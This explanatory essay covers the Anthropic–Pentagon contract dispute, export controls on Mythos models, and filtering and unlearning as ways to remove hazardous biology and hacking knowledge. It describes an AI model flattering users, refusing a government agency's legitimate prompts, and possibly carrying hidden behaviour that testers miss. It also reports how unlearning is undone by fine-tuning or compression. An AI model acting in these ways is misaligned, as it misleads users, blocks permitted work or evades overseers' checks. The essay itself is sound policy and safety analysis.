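### One objection about reliability and one about rights

Amodei objects to using today's leading AI systems to run fully autonomous weapons because they are "simply not reliable enough" and the necessary safeguards don't exist yet. He supports the partly autonomous weapons that Ukraine uses, and he thinks even fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence. His objection would no longer hold if a later version of Claude chose targets dependably and under proper oversight, and Anthropic would then have to drop the limit or find another reason for it.

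A contract could allow for this by ending the limit once the model passed an agreed test. The two sides would still have to decide who runs the test. The Pentagon knows more about combat, but Anthropic knows more about how its models fail, the argument Amodei used to defend the limits in a January email.

The argument for the surveillance limit is mainly about rights. Amodei calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and describes how the government could carry it out lawfully. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a capable model could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A more accurate model would do this better, so technical progress strengthens the objection, as it does with face recognition.

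This objection rests more on principle, but not entirely. Anthropic also warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a concern about reliability. Amodei believes that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not kept up with AI. If Congress prohibited it, people's privacy would matter just as much, but Anthropic would need its own clause less, because "all lawful uses" would no longer include such surveillance.

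People have often treated the two reasons as one. Judge Lin's first ruling, issued in March and reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, opens by describing both limits as a question of whether Claude is ready for safe use. That description fits the weapons limit much better than the surveillance limit. Better engineering could, at least in principle, resolve the dispute about weapons, but it would not make mass surveillance acceptable to someone who objects to it on grounds of liberty.

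### The Pentagon's case for "all lawful uses"

Hegseth argues that the president and the law should determine how the armed forces operate, and that a company's executives should have no veto. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but the public cannot vote Amodei out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of a tool that missions depend on.

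The practical worry has some support. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing incoming missiles would not have time for that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. The Pentagon therefore seems to have been defending its right to decide how Claude is used more than any particular plan.

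This is a strong argument against giving a supplier a say in individual operations. It is weaker against a general limit agreed in advance, because the government decides whether to sign. The government's own lawyers usually interpret the law first, often in secret when national security is involved, so "lawful" is also a less independent standard than it sounds. A supplier's limit can be a useful outside check, but the supplier can drop it whenever it wants the business badly enough. Legislation would be a better check and would also meet the Pentagon's demand that elected officials decide.

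The argument also doesn't show that Anthropic had to sell on the Pentagon's terms. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the switch. The democratic objection would be more serious if every leading developer insisted on the same limits, because a few executives would then in effect be setting military policy. But Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns.

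### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It said it had accepted "all lawful purposes" but that the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The original terms on surveillance mostly referred to existing law. After criticism, OpenAI added a sentence ruling out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would provide the models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances.

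The main criticism is that a promise to obey existing rules adds little to them. Pentagon policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every target. OpenAI's wording therefore seems to allow some fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic's would forbid. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. That might stop the Pentagon from relying on looser rules later, but it would not add limits the rules never contained. The added sentence on surveillance comes closer to Anthropic's position, although much depends on what counts as intentional.

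Amodei was harsher in a memo to his staff, which Judge Lin quotes from a press report. He called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". His judgment deserves somewhat less weight because OpenAI was a rival that had just won a customer from Anthropic. A filter on OpenAI's own servers could at least block a request as it arrived, which Anthropic's contract could not do.

### A contract on a closed network

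Judge Lin described Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon as "purely contractual". Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

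Suppose an agency used a copy of Claude on a closed network to build profiles of a million Americans from purchased location records. Anthropic would receive no alert and might find out years later from a whistleblower or a newspaper. It could then complain of a breach, sue or refuse to supply the next model, but the agency's copy would keep working.

The contract could still have some effect, because it would give government lawyers a reason to reject the project before it began and give an employee who objected a written promise to point to. Anthropic could also threaten to withhold its next model, which would matter because models go out of date so quickly. At a hearing in May, reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". He meant this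 as a difficulty for Anthropic's case, but it also means that a customer who breaks a contract may soon need a newer model from the same supplier.

A refusal trained into the model, by contrast, applies wherever the model is used. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to fix the problem. The refusals worked without anyone at Anthropic having to watch the agency's work, but they also got in the way of a legitimate user.

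Refusals would be a clumsy way to enforce the two disputed limits because they depend on what the model can infer from a request, whereas a contract can forbid a purpose directly. A model asked to summarise one person's movements can't easily determine whether the person is American, whether a judge has issued a warrant, or whether the same agency has made the request a million times. If it is asked which vehicle in an image is a tank, it may have no information about whether a soldier or a missile will act on the answer.

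A contract also makes its restrictions explicit, and this mattered in court. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly build its objections into a future model, turning a use restriction into a hidden capability restriction. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The worry has some basis, since testers can miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, which seems weak evidence that it would impose others in secret.

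### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had issued designations against it under two different supply chain laws. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

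| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under one law | The designation under another law |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether Anthropic could count as a supply chain risk | No, because the law concerns covert sabotage by an adversary | Yes, because the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude |
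| What the Pentagon may do | Choose another supplier by ordinary means | Remove Claude and bar its use in defence work |

Judge Lin also found that the government had acted without giving Anthropic a fair chance to respond. She rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, as well as some claims against individual agencies.

The disagreement arises partly because different actions are under review. A refused contract term may explain why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic. It is a much weaker explanation for why agencies with no military role had to stop too, or why Hegseth told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company. The government conceded to Judge Lin that no statute authorised his instruction to contractors.

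The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Katsas, whose opinion Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length, observed that Anthropic had advocated AI safety since its founding and that the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. The Pentagon acted only when the negotiations failed. Judge Lin replied to a similar argument that the two limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Michael wrote in the memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. This makes it hard to believe that the company's public statements played no part, though they may not have been the main cause.

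In the D.C. Circuit case, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the designation, so she did not decide the free speech question.

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits were right. Under Judge Lin's reasoning, the government could not punish Anthropic for publicly defending its limits, and under Katsas's, the Pentagon could exclude a supplier over its limits. Neither conclusion depended on whether the limits were wise. Neither court ordered the Pentagon to accept the limits or Anthropic to drop them. The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts also did not decide whether it could force a developer to supply a model without restrictions.

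On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Supporters of the request include former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing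 Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

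## Biology and hacking skills in general models: removing them or limiting access

In their contract dispute, Anthropic and the Pentagon both wanted Claude to keep all its abilities. For some abilities, developers also have to decide whether a model should have them at all. A model that knows a lot of virology can help people develop a vaccine or design a dangerous pathogen. A model that finds software flaws can help people fix or exploit them.

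A general model's virology knowledge and hacking skills are spread across the numbers it learned in training, so a developer can't simply delete them. The developer can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns one of these skills, or use unlearning to try to make the finished model forget it.

### Filtering the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Filtering changes that collection:

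1. The developer chooses a subject to exclude and gathers examples of texts about it, along with harmless texts on neighbouring subjects.
2. The developer uses these examples to train a classifier, a smaller model that scores how likely a document is to belong to the excluded subject.
3. The developer sets a threshold and removes every document that scores above it.
4. The developer trains the model from scratch on what is left.

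Researchers also train a twin on the unfiltered collection, so they can give both models the same tests and see what the filter changed.

The threshold matters because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 documents in a billion are hazardous, and that the classifier catches 95% of them but flags one harmless document in a thousand. Filtering would then remove 9,500 hazardous documents and about a million harmless ones, and leave 500 hazardous ones in the data. A lower threshold would catch some of those 500 but remove more ordinary biology.

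*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test of this method on hazardous biology. A search first picked out documents that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words, about 8% of the collection. A classifier then had to examine only those documents, so filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had found.

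The researchers tested the models with public exam questions about harmless facts related to dangerous biology. Many of the questions were easy to guess, and someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did about as well as chance when they had to judge each answer separately. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple choice, though still worse than their unfiltered twin. Knowing facts is only part of being able to do harm, so these scores don't measure the danger directly.

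Anthropic tried something similar with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that filtering reduced a model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or a third. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that it is hard to tell how much filtering would lower a stronger model's score.

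Chen and colleagues also found that a good classifier doesn't guarantee a good filter. Of six classifiers, a large model given written instructions was the best at sorting artificial test documents. But when they added it as a second check on real documents, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

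In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens (words or parts of words) from the training data instead of whole documents. Removing a whole article about hydroponic farming because one sentence mentions food poisoning would be wasteful. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model was so poor at medical text that an ordinary model could have matched it with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, an ordinary model needed about one thirtieth of the computing power to match the filtered one.

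In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

| Excluded from training | Largest model | Effect on the excluded subject | Effect elsewhere |
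|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 6.9 billion parameters | About chance in one test format, above chance in another | No loss observed |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "Medium" size | A third of the margin above chance disappeared | No significant loss |
| Medicine, token by token | 1.8 billion parameters | About chance on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology |
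| Viral proteins | 3 billion parameters | Worse predictions on average | No loss observed on other proteins |

Most of these models are tiny compared with the leading commercial ones, so it matters whether filtering still works as models grow. Rathi and Radford, and Maiwald and colleagues, both found that it worked better on larger models. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones gained about 36% of the usual improvement in predicting mutations in viral proteins, although the margin of error is wide. For other proteins, they gained 99%. But filtering mostly worsened predictions about one family of viruses and had almost no effect on some others, so a good average can hide gaps in a filter.

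Filtering a subject out of a model's training data can make it easier to train the model to refuse questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens from the data and then trained the model to refuse medical questions. It refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. Removing whole documents worked less well, because that model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

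### Making a finished model forget

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the knowledge. The developer collects texts about the subject the model should forget and texts about subjects it should retain. Further training then adjusts the model's weights to scramble its internal activity when it processes the first set of texts and to preserve that activity when it processes the second.

Suppressing a capability in a trained model takes much less compute than training a new model, and it works well on ordinary tests. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with circuit breaking, a method of this kind, and circuit breaking worked slightly better on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

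Unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes an argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), existing unlearning methods also fail when somebody compresses the model to four bits per number. People compress models to run them on cheaper computers, so they could restore hazardous knowledge unintentionally.

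### How long filtering lasts

Filtering is more durable than safeguards added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the excluded subject. The models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards of the other kind.

That is a large improvement, but Maiwald and colleagues calculate that someone with a suitable collection of texts could reverse the filtering for less than $100 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues expect the texts to be harder to get than the computing. Even the harmless stand-in texts and exam questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and hazardous material would probably require rarer expertise.

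The protein study supports this, since Maiwald and colleagues already had the missing protein data and restored the largest model's performance with about $80 of computing. Filtering therefore seems to protect best against people who can't easily assemble the missing knowledge. It does much less to stop a well-equipped laboratory, although such a laboratory may not need the model's help.

### Supplying the missing facts

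A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each question with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Filtering had removed facts, but the models could still draw conclusions from a passage.

This matters more now that many models can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the same tool without the model. That is a fair reply when the answer is in one document, but it is less convincing when someone must find twenty papers and understand how they fit together, because a capable model could do much of that work.

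Circuit breaking stopped models from answering even when the passage contained the answer, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the missing information.

A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers can make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only. The company would then mostly need to restrict access to the database, which is much easier than restricting access to knowledge inside a model.

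### A module that the developer can remove

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities. If a vaccine laboratory needs the virology and the public doesn't, the developer has to train two models, which is extremely expensive for large ones. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose adding a small removable module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology text, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared part of the model does so only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge should then accumulate in the module, which the developer can remove for the public and keep for the laboratory.

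The researchers tested the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, with models of up to 5 billion parameters. Four modules give 16 possible combinations from a single training run. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering, and better when half the training texts had no label for their subject. With half the labels missing, the modular model did only as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for the filtered model.

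Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

Such modules would make it harder to distinguish restricting a capability from restricting its use. The public would get a model that really lacked the virology knowledge, but the developer would still have the complete model and would have to decide which laboratories to trust with it.

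### Why hacking is harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which come from a small share of the training documents, but less well on general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Hacking depends on understanding how programs work and noticing where they go wrong, so it is much more than a collection of facts, though it isn't a tendency either.

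Suppose a program copies a customer's name into a space that holds 50 letters without checking the name's length. A programmer needs to recognise this mistake to fix it, and an attacker needs the same knowledge to exploit it. If a developer removed every text about such mistakes from a model's training data, the model would probably often make them when writing programs.

A developer might try to remove only the last step, the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. But defenders also build working attacks, to confirm that a flaw is real and that a repair has worked. Often the only difference between them and attackers is that they have the computer owner's permission.

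Roland and colleagues built a cybersecurity module, but they trained it on academic papers and measured how well the model predicted the words in such papers. Their results are poor evidence that anyone could remove the ability to break into computers from a model that is excellent at programming. They acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous ability overlaps substantially with a useful one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists attack and defence in cybersecurity as an example where it is still unclear whether the two can be separated.

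There is a good case for removing some hazardous biology knowledge, which most users will never miss. The case for removing hacking skills is much weaker, and developers have mostly tried to control who gets the model instead.

### Mythos for selected companies

According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill emerged from general training. The company says that by the time it announced the model, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about).

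Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a consortium of technology companies, through Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). This was meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Willison (2026) accepted this reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

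The restriction gives defenders a head start. It makes sense only if other developers could eventually build such a model, since otherwise Anthropic could keep Mythos to itself, and only if attackers don't already have one. How much it helps depends on how quickly people repair the flaws and whether the repairs reach hospitals and small firms outside the consortium. The restriction also lets a private company decide who may use the best tool to defend themselves.

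### Eighteen days of export controls

By June 2026 Anthropic had a successor, Mythos 5, and a safeguarded model for the public, Claude Fable 5. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The requirement applied anywhere in the world and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

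The stated reason was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report on the letter, relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). The order concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. Companies that sell software online don't usually know their customers' nationality, so it is hard for them to follow such a rule without shutting everyone out.

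About two weeks later, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* calls export controls a "blunt tool" for this purpose. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

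Nationality is a poor predictor of who will misuse a model. Under the order, a Canadian nurse would have needed a licence just as a Russian spy would, but an American criminal would not. The government might answer that it was worried about foreign armies in particular and had little time to devise a better test. That could justify using the rule for a few weeks in an emergency, but not keeping it permanently.

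The order also took effect almost at once, which was possible only because both models ran under Anthropic's control. If the company had published the models' weights, it could not have switched off copies that others had downloaded.

### When anyone can download the weights

Publishing a model's weights lets users strip out its safeguards, and Casper and colleagues add that nobody can then monitor what people do with the model or recall the copies. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and restored the earlier version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

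This has already happened on a large scale. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. People have also trained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Contractual limits like those Anthropic set for the Pentagon would do little to restrain an anonymous person who has downloaded a model.

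The developer of an open model can restrict the capability only before release. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its open model, gpt-oss, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Companies publish too little about their filters for outsiders to work out why. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about this.

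Open weights therefore strengthen the case for removal, but they also limit what it can achieve. A person who has the weights can train the missing knowledge back in, so filtering makes misuse slower and more difficult without preventing it. If nobody can separate hacking from programming, a developer can't publish an excellent programming model without also publishing its hacking skills. The developer must then choose whether to publish the weights now, later or never.

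Delaying the release of an open model also has drawbacks. Open models let independent researchers study nearly the best systems, and they reduce the power of the few companies that own the closed ones. Maiwald and colleagues warn that open models may offer the same dangerous abilities as leading ones within a few months, so a delay may achieve little if somebody else publishes a similar model. A few months are still valuable if defenders use them to repair their software. The delay helps less in biology, because a new vaccine or better protection against infection usually takes longer to prepare.

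### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, would put most of the defences elsewhere. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades and under human control. Their argument about misuse runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether a task is harmful usually depends on its context.
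2. A model often can't see that context. An email that tricks an employee into giving away a password may look much like an ordinary business email.
3. Developers therefore can't make a model that is useful for ordinary tasks and reliably refuses harmful ones.
4. So the main defences should be downstream of the model, where the attack arrives, such as filters that detect fraudulent emails.

They also oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. This concentrates power and creates single points of failure, since everyone depends on a few companies keeping their models safe. They prefer resilience, meaning that society should be able to withstand misuse.

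This position suits hacking well. A bank with fewer software flaws is safer against every attacker, whichever model the attacker uses. Project Glasswing is partly a downstream defence, because it aims to repair other people's software, but it also depends on limiting the model to a few users for a while. The position assumes that defenders have enough time, and a model that finds thousands of unknown flaws gives them a lot to fix quickly.

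It suits biology less well. Downstream defences exist there too, and companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check what customers are asking for. But nobody can repair a human body overnight the way they can repair a program, and a single failure could kill many people. Filtering also avoids the second step of the argument, because the developer doesn't need to know why somebody is asking about a subject the model never learned. However, a vaccine researcher asking about that subject gets no help either.

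Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest against relying on refusals, and weaker against removing a small body of knowledge that few people need. Someone could accept it for hacking and still support filtering out such knowledge in biology.

### A bill to outlaw superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than filtering. On 23 September 2026 they unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules exist (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). Congress has not passed it.

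*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

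The bill also covers "precursor" traits, meaning any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, according to Del Schlangen's Reason article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

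Schlangen objects that existing systems already have these traits. The bill's sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If that is true, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models. It would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

This objection seems right about the wording. The sponsors could answer that they do want to stop the leading companies, and that a ban that took effect only once superintelligence existed would come too late. But their summary describes a pause on development, whereas a ban on possession would also apply to existing models that people use every day. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. That bill would cover fewer of today's systems, but legislators would still have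 to define recursive self-improvement, a term that appears only once in the present bill and is not defined there.

Under the bill, a new federal agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". The research on filtering and unlearning suggests that companies couldn't comply by editing a finished model. Unlearning doesn't last, and nobody has shown how to remove a model's hacking skills without damaging its programming skills. An attack is unauthorised if the computer's owner hasn't permitted it, so a model that can carry out an authorised test can also carry out an unauthorised attack. Companies might have to retrain their models from scratch with much weaker programming skills, or withdraw them.

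### Risk, control and who decides

The bill bans superintelligence whatever its owner's purpose, much as the 1997 mine ban does with mines. Its sponsors justify this mostly by the risks, though such a ban might suggest that they consider superintelligence wrong in itself. Sen. Bernie Sanders calls AI "an existential threat to humanity". In the press release from his office, Casar says that superintelligence could endanger Americans' security, freedom and lives, and that Congress should ban systems "too powerful to control".

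Most of these objections would no longer apply if researchers learned to control such systems reliably. The pause fits this reasoning because it would end once the new agency had working rules. The sponsors' summary includes no such condition for ending the ban on superintelligence itself. Someone could defend a ban with no end date by arguing that reliable control may never be proven and a mistake would be irreversible, but that is still an argument about risk.

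Sanders also gives a reason that doesn't depend on accidents. He says that the future of humanity cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" and that people throughout the world must determine it. Suppose a company built a superintelligent system that worked perfectly and always obeyed its owners. There would be no danger of losing control, but this objection would be stronger because the owners would have more power than any government. The objection resembles Winner's claim that some technologies require a particular arrangement of power, but it is mainly about who owns the system, and it might not apply to one accountable to a democratic public. To show that superintelligence is wrong in itself, the sponsors would have to argue that nobody should have such a system, even with everyone's consent, and they have not done so.
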